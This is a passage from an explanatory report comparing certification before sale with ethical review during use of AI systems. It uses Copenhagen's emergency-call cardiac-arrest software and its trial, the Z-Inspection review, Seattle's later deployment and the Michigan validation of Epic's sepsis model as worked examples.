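# Ethical review of AI systems already in use, compared with certification before sale

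## Certification before sale and review during use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems alert hospital staff to patients who may be getting worse, help dispatchers recognise emergencies over the telephone, and have helped city officials choose which welfare applications to investigate. Some of these systems go through pre-market certification, an official or accredited decision that the manufacturer may sell a product for a stated purpose. Some go through post-deployment ethical review once people already depend on them. This review is a structured examination of whether the system treats the people it affects acceptably, and of what should happen if it does not. Medical devices also fall under post-market surveillance, the legal duty to collect and act on information about a product after its sale. A system can do well in one of these examinations and badly in another, largely because the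 examiners have different evidence.

### What a certifier decides, and on what evidence

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as an attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. Certification is valuable because it gives buyers information they cannot get on their own. Bias in a system's outputs shows up only over many observations, more than a single hospital may ever gather, and only insiders know how thoroughly the developer tested the system. An assessor can investigate both and report a conclusion to buyers.

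For a medical device, that conclusion is only that the manufacturer may sell this product for this intended purpose. In the United States, the decision is often a clearance by the Food and Drug Administration. In Europe, the manufacturer puts the CE marking on the product to declare that it conforms to the law, and an outside body first checks riskier devices. The EU device regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Parliament and Council, 2017), defines the intended purpose by the manufacturer's own label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation, and defines "performance" as the ability to achieve that purpose. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2025) also puts a well-understood intended purpose first among its principles for machine learning in devices. So a certificate for software that helps dermatologists assess skin lesions doesn't show how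 well the same software would work in a pharmacy with no doctor present.

*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) reviews 41 papers on health AI and sets out a sequence of tests. Developers first test the model on held-back portions of their own data, then on at least one dataset from another hospital or period, then on current patients at several centres, and ideally then run a randomised trial. The trial often never happens. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft for manufacturers, accepts a range of studies depending on the device's risk. The less demanding options are retrospective studies and "silent mode", in which the software runs in the real workflow but clinicians cannot see its output. Where a doctor will make the final decision, the draft recommends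 testing doctor and software together.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports a full cycle of self-certification, in which the applicant certifies its own system, for software that reads emotions from faces. Technical tests exposed reliability problems that a review of the documents alone could have missed.

Certification is a technical examination, but like ethical review it also involves moral judgement. A test produces an error rate, and someone has to decide whether that rate is low enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, holds that the acceptable level of risk cannot be derived from the training data or left to the developer, so someone outside must set it before a pass or fail result means anything. The factors IMDRF lists for this judgement are also partly moral: how serious the condition is, whether a later check would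 catch an error, and how directly an output leads to treatment.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is right for the system's users and the job they need done. Suppose a clinic orders dictation software that must get 95 of every 100 words right. Software that meets this target passes verification even if most of its errors fall on drug names and doses. Validation should reveal that overall word accuracy was the wrong measure.

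The literature uses "verification" and "validation" inconsistently. Morley and colleagues swap the two terms, using "verification" for the question "is this the right solution?" Medical researchers also use "external validation" to mean testing a model on data from outside the setting where its developers built it, which is narrower than asking whether the specification was right.

Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification can fail. A certificate can be false because the product never met the criteria, or accurate but useless because meeting the criteria does not achieve the scheme's purpose. More careful testing helps prevent false certificates, but it does not fix badly chosen criteria, whose flaws often become apparent only once people use the product.

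### What a reviewer can see once a system is in use

After release, a reviewer can examine the inputs the system receives in use, including the incomplete records and calls over bad phone lines that a tidy test set leaves out. The reviewer can also watch staff, read complaints, find out what happened to patients or applicants, and talk to people the system harmed. The deployer (the hospital, city or company that uses the system) holds much of this material, while the manufacturer may hold little of it.

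Review during use probably adds most to certification by covering staff behaviour. People may come to trust software over their own judgement, stop reading its alerts because there are too many, or lose a skill they no longer practise. IMDRF warns that over-reliance can develop over time and may go undetected in both testing and early use. More careful checks before sale would not solve this, because the habit has not yet formed.

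*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. A larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature concerned how people interact with a system, which the team reads as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Participants also described problems with evidence collected during use. One expected that only unhappy users would answer pop-up surveys. The correct answers needed to check a system's outputs often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive.

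Someone reviewing an AI system during use may have less access to it than the certifier had before sale. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by access. A company's own teams can inspect the model and its training data, trusted third parties get controlled access, and outside researchers and users can usually only submit inputs and study the outputs. A certifier may have read files that the manufacturer would never show to a university team, but can't observe how the system will behave over time once it is in use. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) points out that AI has few established ways to collect that evidence, whereas aviation has mandatory incident reporting and medicines are monitored for side effects after sale.

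### Ethical review and safety surveillance

The EU device regulation requires surveillance by manufacturers, who must systematically collect and review experience with their devices to spot any need for corrective or preventive action. The gravest category, a "serious incident", covers events that led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health.

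Ethical review has no such fixed form. One well-documented method is Z-Inspection, which its developers describe in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023). It is voluntary and non-binding, and they intend it to complement checks of legal compliance. In their experience, a team of ten to twenty people works best, with specialists in the field, engineers, lawyers, ethicists, users and representatives of the people affected. The team first establishes who asked for the review and how the results will be used. It then works through scenarios of the system in its setting, lists problems in plain words, checks the owner's claims against evidence and makes recommendations. Unlike a certifier, who takes the product as given, the team can also ask whether AI is the most appropriate and ethical answer to the problem at all, a question the developers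 expect no law to settle.

Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues have applied their ethical review method to a heart-disease device that already carried the CE marking, so one product can undergo both certification and ethical review. In their review of the Copenhagen emergency-call software, *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021), they asked separately whether the system was trustworthy and whether its use was. DataEthics.eu's *How to use the EU's Trustworthy AI guidelines in practice* stresses that this review only raised issues and gave advice, and neither approved the system nor judged it unethical.

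An owner can refuse a voluntary review or set aside its advice. Vetter and colleagues carried out their assessments jointly with the systems' owners and noticed that owners tended to control how a system's likely effects on people were described, so they insisted on precise claims backed by evidence. They also believe that owners agreed to a wider inquiry because its findings would not be binding. This seems plausible, but it is the reviewers' own impression.

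Surveillance and ethical review overlap when bad treatment causes bodily harm. If a tool misses an illness more often in women than in men, a safety team should see a performance problem and an ethicist should see unfairness, and both need outcomes broken down by sex. A confusing display that misleads nurses also concerns both, because the EU device regulation counts use errors caused by poor ergonomics as incidents. The two diverge when nothing malfunctions. Patients may never learn that software ranked them for treatment, and no incident form has a field for recording this. Harm can also be spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single case looks like an incident, a difficulty that Rao and colleagues found in the literature on incident reporting.

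Before sale, a certifier can refuse a system without disrupting existing work. Once a system is in use, people have arranged their work around it, so withdrawing it raises moral problems of its own. Owners may retrain staff, change the software's alert threshold, limit who uses it, or switch it off. Vadlamani and colleagues note that corrections at this stage must be made too quickly to retrain the whole model. Morley and colleagues therefore want a plan for safe removal from the start and, for systems that nobody can monitor properly, licences that expire.

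### Counting errors

Three measures recur in reviews of alert systems. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system or person flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a system or person correctly leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that turn out to be true cases. It depends on sensitivity and specificity and also on prevalence, the share of people in the group who have the condition:

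PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

The top line counts correct alerts. The bottom line adds the false ones.

A hypothetical tool that warns of blood clots has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. On a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, it correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900 patients. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore 47 per cent. In a clinic where only 10 of 1,000 patients have a clot, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, catches 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms. The PPV drops to about 7 per cent, and the clinic's nurses see about twelve false alarms for every correct alert. If the manufacturer had tested the tool on records of which half were true cases, the PPV would have been 89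 per cent.

The formula also explains why honest reviewers can disagree. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica objected that its false positive rate, which is one minus specificity, was higher for Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning roughly that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate regardless of race. Calibration is closely related to PPV. If the rate of recorded reoffending differs between two groups, a tool that produces some false positives and has equal sensitivity and specificity in both groups must have unequal PPVs. The parties wanted different measures to be equal across groups, so better data would not have settled the dispute.

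Any of this is harder to measure in use than in a test. Alerts leave a record, but missed cases go unnoticed unless somebody follows up the patients the system did not flag. A correct warning may also be logged as a false alarm if a nurse acts on it and the patient never falls ill.

### Drift

An AI system's performance can fall after release, even if its code stays the same, because of drift, which is a change in the inputs it receives or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Data drift usually means a change in the inputs. For example, a hospital might buy new scanners whose images differ in contrast from those its software was trained on. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If a new drug halved deaths from pneumonia, a model that predicts those deaths from age, temperature and blood results would overstate the risk, because patients with the same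 readings as before would now be less likely to die.

Software can detect data drift by comparing this month's inputs with those in the test set, without knowing how any patient fared. Detecting concept drift requires someone to collect patient outcomes, because the inputs can still look normal. The causes of drift that IMDRF lists include shifts in the patient population and changes in how clinicians manage patients, and an alert system may itself change how clinicians manage patients. In its draft, IMDRF asks manufacturers to monitor for drift continuously but concedes that they may depend on hospitals for much of the data.

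### The choice of cases

The systems in the following sections received different amounts of scrutiny before release. The British skin-cancer software went through certification as a medical device. The American hospital prediction tools and the general-purpose chatbots reached users without a comparable certification decision. Amsterdam's welfare model and the chatbots were checked both before and after release, so the findings from each stage can be compared for the same system. The Copenhagen software comes first because its reviewers set out to review the ethics of a system that was already analyzing real emergency calls and advising dispatchers.

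## Copenhagen: software that listens to emergency calls for cardiac arrest

When a person's heart stops outside hospital, someone nearby has to start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions that keep blood moving. The chance of survival falls by about 10 per cent for every minute without it. Callers often don't realise what has happened, so the emergency dispatcher must recognise the arrest from the conversation and talk them through CPR. Dispatchers get little practice at recognising one. Only about 1 per cent of calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service concern a cardiac arrest, and each of its roughly 65 dispatchers, all nurses or paramedics, handles 10 to 20 such calls a year. In 2014 they missed more than a quarter of the arrests.

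The service began working with Corti in 2016. Corti was a new Danish company whose speech-recognition software looked for patterns in conversations. The service had just studied about 1,300 cardiac arrest calls to find out what the missed ones had in common. Den Præhospitale Virksomhed's slides, *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), list the service's research questions: whether software could recognise an arrest over the telephone, whether it could catch arrests that staff missed, how it should alert staff, and how it would affect survival. The later studies answer the first two questions fairly well, but they did not measure survival.

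### How the software works

Corti's software turns the live call into text, and a second program uses the text to estimate every second how likely a cardiac arrest is. When the estimate passes a fixed threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen, and the dispatcher may act on it or ignore it. For example, the estimate rises if the caller says that the patient is unconscious, and the alert appears if the caller also mentions blue lips.

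An earlier version also analysed background noise, because the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest is a strong sign of one. Passing buses and scraping chairs made similar sounds and set off many false alarms, so the service's researchers and Corti's developers limited the software to spoken words. They also favoured sensitivity over specificity, because they thought a missed arrest did much more harm than a false alarm.

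### Recorded calls and early claims

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the software on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014. They checked the results against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry, which covers cases where a bystander or an ambulance crew attempted resuscitation. Of the 918 arrests they could analyse, the software recognised 772, including 117 that the dispatchers had missed, and the dispatchers had recognised 665, including 10 that the software missed. The median time to recognition was 44 seconds for the software and 54 seconds for the dispatchers.

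The team tested the software only on recordings it had not been trained on, but all the recordings came from one city and one year. The software gave its yes-or-no answer at the end of each call, too late to help anyone. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledged this and called for tests in other cities and languages and, ideally, a randomised trial that measured survival.

Publicity for the software was less cautious. In June 2018, before the randomised trial had begun, the World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* described it as a tool that "has been used within the country to prevent deaths". Salian wrote in *AI Hotline*, on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, that the software could cut the number of undetected arrests by almost half. In the 2014 recordings, the software did catch 117 of the 253 arrests that dispatchers had missed, or 46 per cent. But undetected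 arrests would fall by that much only if every alert came in time and every dispatcher acted on it.

### The randomised trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether dispatchers did better with the alerts. The trial used the same model as before on live calls from September 2018 to the end of 2019. Whenever the software flagged a possible arrest, a random-number program determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. For the control group, the software logged the time of the alert but did not display it. The lead researcher had introduced the system at four one-hour staff meetings, and a month-long pilot had given most dispatchers a chance to see an alert.

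The service received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the software processed only 169,049, about 75 per cent, because its servers were too small and often went down. The outages affected cardiac arrests and other calls equally, so they probably did not distort the comparison. The researchers randomised 5,242 suspected arrests and then excluded 4,588, mostly because the registry showed no arrest, which left 654 real arrests.

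Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 per cent) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) when they did not. The difference is 2.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.6 to +6.8 points (author's calculation). The trial did not show a benefit, but its results are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain that would remove about 70 per cent of the misses in this group.

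Blomberg and colleagues report P = .15 for the difference. If the alerts had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear in about 15 of 100 such trials. A standard test on the published counts gives about .23 (author's own calculation). One of their tables gives 93.7 per cent where the counts give 93.1, so the paper probably contains a small error. The result is not statistically significant with either P value.

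The alerts also did not make dispatchers noticeably faster. Average time to recognition was 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, and the others did so 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Dispatchers gave CPR instructions in 65 per cent of calls with alerts and 62 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

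The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, roughly the gap between software and dispatchers across all arrests in the 2014 recordings. But the trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognise most of those without help. They had missed 15 per cent of the flagged arrests in the recordings and missed 32 of 336, or 9.5 per cent, in the trial's control group, so even perfect use of the alerts could not have produced a 10-point gain. The trial was also too small to detect a smaller effect reliably. It would have needed about 460 arrests in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting whether the alerts halved the number of missed arrests (author's own calculation).

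The team also registered the trial late. The paper dates the registration to August 2019, almost a year after the trial started. The public entry, Emergency Medical Services, Capital Region, Denmark's *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls* (2019), first appeared on 27 December, four days before enrolment ended. Late registration makes it hard to check whether researchers chose their main outcome after seeing the data. This matters less than usual here, because the main outcome went against the hypothesis.

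### The software's accuracy on live calls

As a detector, the software performed about as well on live calls as on recordings.

| | Software, 2014 recordings | Dispatchers, 2014 | Software, live calls 2018–19 | Dispatchers, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

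The positive predictive value is low because cardiac arrest is rare. Of the 169,049 live calls, 1,110 involved cardiac arrest. A sensitivity of 85.0 per cent means the software correctly flagged about 944 of these. It also wrongly flagged about 4,366 of the other 167,939 calls, given its specificity of 97.4 per cent. Only about 944 of the 5,310 alerts, or nearly 18 per cent, were therefore correct.

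A certifier who tested the software alone would have found a stable product that detected a larger share of cardiac arrests than trained staff did. To learn that the alerts barely changed what dispatchers did, the certifier would have had to test the software with dispatchers at work.

Blomberg and colleagues also write that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if they had heeded the software. That figure is the sum of the misses in the two trial groups, though a reader could easily take it as a share of the 1,110 total arrests it appears beside. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests despite an alert and 32 when the alert was withheld, so they failed to act on a warning only in the first 22.

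The researchers estimate that acting on every alert would have meant sending out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each of the 54 arrests. Whether this is too many depends on which other patients would have waited longer, which the trial did not measure.

### Alert fatigue and other explanations

Staff who see many false or unhelpful alerts may stop responding even to correct ones, which is called alert fatigue. Zicari and colleagues, whose ethical review came out six months after the trial, suspected it in Copenhagen because fewer than one alert in five was correct. They mistakenly attributed this to "low sensitivity". The software's sensitivity was high, but its positive predictive value was low.

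Overload seems an unlikely explanation. If 65 dispatchers shared the 2,581 displayed alerts evenly over 16 months, each saw two or three a month (author's own calculation). In permanent use, with every alert displayed and no outages, each would see about seven a month. Distrust seems more likely, and would have been reasonable. By the end of the trial, the average dispatcher had seen about 40 alerts, of which about 33 were false.

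There are other possible explanations. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more. Zicari and colleagues wondered whether dispatchers had thought the tool was meant to expose their mistakes, and whether the alert needed a sound. The service could test some of these ideas, because the trial recorded when each alert appeared and whether the dispatcher heeded it. If dispatchers heeded fewer alerts as false alarms accumulated, that would suggest fatigue or learned distrust. If they heeded few from the first week, the training or the display would be a more likely cause.

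### Permanent use before publication

The service put the software into production in autumn 2020, with its chief executive's permission. The trial had stopped enrolling patients in December 2019, but its results did not come out until 6 January 2021. The service may already have known them. It could have argued that the alert added little to dispatchers' work and might still help, but the review does not give the service's reasons.

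The region's public account left out the trial's disappointing result. *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), Region Hovedstaden's catalogue of AI projects, describes the software under a heading that translates as "Artificial intelligence saves more lives". In it Freddy Lippert, the service's director and a co-author of both studies, says that dispatchers recognise 75 per cent of arrests at best and that the software makes it possible to recognise 10 per cent more. This fairly describes what the software detects, but the trial had not shown that dispatchers recognised more arrests with its help. Corti's website also presents Copenhagen as a success and credits the software with helping operators make urgent diagnoses.

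### The ethical review of July 2021

Zicari and colleagues reviewed the system with Z-Inspection, the voluntary method described earlier. They measured it against ethics guidelines that an expert group appointed by the European Commission had published in April 2019. According to these guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, robust and ethical. The guidelines rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how and why a system reaches its outputs. From these the expert group derived seven requirements:

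- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability

The guidelines are general and do not explain what fairness means in an emergency call, or how reviewing a system in use should differ from reviewing one during design. Z-Inspection is meant to fill that gap in three phases.

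In the set-up phase, the organisers checked for conflicts of interest, assembled about 30 specialists and patient representatives, and agreed on the limits of the review. The team kept Corti out of the discussions to avoid a conflict of interest and did not sign a confidentiality agreement with the company.

The assess phase began with scenarios, in which the team and the service's researchers worked through who takes part in a call, what each person wants and where the software comes in. A caller wants clear instructions, for example, while a bereaved family may later want to know whether a person or a machine made a mistake. Members then described possible problems in their own words, and said they found so many that it was hard to stop. Four working groups separately matched the problems to the EU's principles and requirements, and a workshop merged the results into an agreed list of ten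 issues.

| Issue | EU principle | EU requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the software advises dispatchers or controls them | Autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Protection of callers' and patients' personal data | Prevention of harm | Privacy and data governance |
| Consent and ethics approval for the trial | Autonomy | Human agency, as a fundamental right |
| Too little variety of language, accent and voice in the training data | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
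| Harm from false alarms | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety |
| Outputs that nobody can interpret | Explicability | Transparency |
| Vulnerability to cyberattack | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety |
| Doubtful usefulness | Prevention of harm | Societal and environmental wellbeing |
| Lack of diversity in the trials | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
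| Unclear status as a medical device | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety |

A test of accuracy would have missed several of these. The regional research ethics committee had waived the need for ethical approval, so only dispatchers had consented to the trial, and callers did not know that software was analysing their words. The service's researchers told the team that the system had no CE marking. Zicari and colleagues thought the software very likely counted as a medical device, and concluded that it would need the marking under the EU device regulation, which had begun to apply in May 2021.

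The team also listed nine tensions, or conflicts between values:

- autonomy and accuracy
- privacy and accuracy
- autonomy and quality of service
- fairness and accuracy
- safety and efficiency
- accuracy and explainability
- security and accessibility
- usefulness and economic interests
- safety and convenience

It classed eight of them as "true dilemmas", which any AI system for this task would face. The exception was the conflict between autonomy and quality of service, which concerned consent. The team traced it to this particular system.

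The most interesting conflict is over whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert. Wrongly dismissing a correct alert harms the patient as much as abandoning a correct suspicion because the software gave no alert. The software detects more arrests than dispatchers do, so requiring them to act on its alerts should save lives. The team weighed this against the value of keeping a trained person in control and responsible. In the trial, such a requirement would have caught the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert, but it would also have sent out many unnecessary ambulances. Needless CPR is a smaller worry because, although it can break ribs, a conscious patient would probably fight it off.

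In the resolve phase, the team made five provisional recommendations:

1. Help dispatchers understand each prediction, for instance by highlighting the words that contributed most to it.
2. Retrain the software on more representative calls, or warn dispatchers when a call is unlike those in its training data.
3. Involve potential patients and callers in redesigning the system.
4. Study how the dispatchers' questions affect the software's accuracy, and adapt the questions if necessary.
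5. Ask the Danish authorities whether the system needs a CE marking.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the review

Blomberg and Christensen, who had run the trial, co-authored the review. Its main text calls it a joint "self-assessment", although the abstract describes the team as independent. Their involvement gave the team access to details of the service that outsiders would have struggled to get, but it also meant that people with a stake in the system helped to describe its faults.

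Excluding Corti removed one conflict of interest but deprived the team of technical evidence. The company owned the model, so the reviewers could not inspect or retrain it. They received anonymised trial data, without audio, and used it to reproduce the trial's results. This checked the published findings, but not how the software reached its predictions. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 article, still uses the Copenhagen system as its example of AI without explanations.

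Much of the rest was unverified, and Zicari and colleagues left checking the claims against evidence for a later paper. Some of their statements also conflict. They write in one passage that dispatchers attended workshops to design the alert, and in another that dispatchers took no part in designing the system. Both can be true if "the system" excludes the alert, but whether dispatchers helped design the alert matters, because the team also speculates that they may have designed one that was too easy to ignore. The first recommendation treats dispatchers' distrust as a finding of the trial, although the trial did not measure trust and the team elsewhere calls the distrust a hypothesis. It also suggests that explanations might refer to tone of voice or breathing, which the software no longer used.

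The team could have checked some of its concerns about bias against published data. It worried that the data over-represented older men, but in the 2014 recordings the software recognised 85 per cent of arrests in men and 83 per cent in women (author's own calculation). The reviewers also heard, correctly, that the software missed more arrests when the caller was not with the patient. Dispatchers did worse than the software on such calls, recognising 11 of 44 arrests to the software's 19 when the caller could not reach the patient at all.

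Language is a more serious concern. The software processes English speech as if it were Danish, while some dispatchers can switch to English or German. The team heard in a workshop that the software missed more cardiac arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect, but gives no figures.

Sorting the issues under EU headings also had a drawback. None of the ten falls under accountability, although the team discusses at length how hard it would be for an injured patient to prove that secret software was defective. The team also seems to apply the label "true dilemma" too freely in places. It blames the conflict between fairness and accuracy on biased training data, and its second recommendation is to fix that data. If this would work, the conflict is specific to this version of the software.

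The review's largest gap is its lack of advice on other ways to raise recognition. The reviewers doubted the system's usefulness, yet all five of their recommendations assume that it will stay. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* examined calls from 2016 in which nobody had started CPR beforehand. Dispatchers recognised 71 per cent of the arrests in Copenhagen, 83 per cent in Stockholm and 96 per cent in Oslo. The cities may differ in their patients and records, but Oslo's rate is well above the software's 85 per cent. In Copenhagen's own 2014 calls, dispatchers were much more likely to recognise an arrest if they had asked whether the patient was conscious. Better questioning might therefore have achieved much of what the service wanted from the software.

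### What happened next

It is unclear whether the promised paper with the verified findings ever appeared, or whether the service acted on the recommendations. The region described the software as a permanent aid in 2021, but it is unclear whether Copenhagen's dispatchers still use it.

Z-Inspection has spread. *Auditing of AI* (2024), a review of auditing methods, notes its use in health care and environmental monitoring. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) recommends it as preparation for the EU's AI law, and reports that the method brought health systems closer to ethical principles and raised stakeholders' trust. Its source for these benefits is work led by Zicari, who helped create the method, so independent evidence would be more convincing. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a team used the method while designing a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic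 data, and considered Korean AI law as well as the EU guidelines.

In November 2021 Corti announced through Business Wire that Seattle's fire department was using Corti Triage, which guides call-takers through their questions, to help save "more lives". The Copenhagen trial did not test that product. Since December 2023 the department has also used Corti's AI on live medical calls to identify patients who may not need an ambulance. The software prompts dispatchers to transfer them to a nurse-staffed call centre in Texas, GeekWire reported. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, revealed that the department had done this for more than two years without telling callers.

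The new purpose changes who a mistake can harm. A false alert in Copenhagen may send an ambulance to someone who does not need it, whereas a wrong prompt in Seattle may leave someone who does need one talking to a nurse. The accuracy figures from Copenhagen therefore offer little reassurance about Seattle. The department responds that dispatchers, not the software, make the decision, and it repeated this to city officials in September 2026, according to EMS1. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers mostly acted as they would have without the alerts. If Seattle's dispatchers did the same, the prompts would do little harm, but the department's medical director credits the software with increasing transfers to the nurse line.

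Seattle Fire Department's formal assessment of the system came late. Its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), which also covers the risks of AI, is dated 31 August 2026 and still calls the system a pilot. FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo warned that such software could be biased by accent, disability or race, and that the department did not address the warning before live use began. Experts have called on the city to suspend the software until it completes a public evaluation.

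## Two hospital prediction tools reviewed by outsiders: sepsis alerts and care-programme scores

The researchers who examined two American hospital tools most closely had no part in building them and worked from records that hospitals already held. In Copenhagen, by contrast, emergency service staff helped to review their own software. The first American tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make the organs fail. Hundreds of hospitals had it by 2021. The second tool scores patients so that health systems can offer extra care to those who seem to need it most. Scores of this kind covered roughly 200 million Americans a year.

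Neither tool appears to have had a regulator's approval when hospitals adopted it. The American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated algorithms in healthcare* (2022) uses Epic's model as its example. It is less clear whether the model needed approval, because US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration has since cleared a rival sepsis tool from Bayesian Health, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*, so the agency treats some sepsis alerts as devices. The care score ranks people for a service and does not diagnose them, and there is no sign that any regulator reviewed it before sale.

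### The Michigan validation of 2021

In 2021, 56 per cent of American hospitals and health systems used electronic health record software from Epic Systems. Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, multiplies items from a patient's record by fixed weights, adds up the results and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which an alert appears. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

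*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Doctors have no single agreed definition of sepsis, so the team combined two. Patients counted as having sepsis if they met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if they had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one of organ failure, all within six hours. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent.

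The team measured discrimination, which is how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from patients without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic had reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the team found an AUROC of 0.63 in Michigan.

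At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18 per cent of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was therefore 33 per cent and its positive predictive value 12 per cent. Specificity was about 83 per cent (author's own calculation).

Staff already knew about many of the 843 cases the model caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the hospital would have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays for each patient whose treatment the alert might have brought forward (author's own calculation). Those 183 make up 7 per cent of all the sepsis cases. Some news coverage misreported them as 7 per cent of the cases that doctors had missed, which would make the model look even worse than it was.

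In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between their results and Epic's to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The developers had in effect trained the model to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong, but he thought its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

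Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. A higher threshold would cut false alarms but miss more cases, and it could not improve the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold. Michigan's own operations committee had also chosen the threshold of 6 for the hospital's alerts. The objection about tuning is stronger, since *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies and found very large differences between sites, with a pooled AUROC of 0.65.

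Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had cited the same 183 patients as evidence that the model contributed little. Both descriptions are accurate, and choosing between them means deciding how many false alarms a hospital should accept to treat one person sooner.

### Predictions made before the doctor acted

The 2021 study excluded scores calculated after the patient met the definition of sepsis. Doctors often act before then, and the software calculates its scores from records that include those actions.

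Suppose a doctor finds a patient feverish and confused at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so the score jumps at 10:15 and triggers an alert. At 11:00 the patient's blood pressure falls and she meets the formal definition of sepsis. A conventional evaluation counts the alert as a warning 45 minutes before sepsis began, although the doctor had suspected sepsis before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

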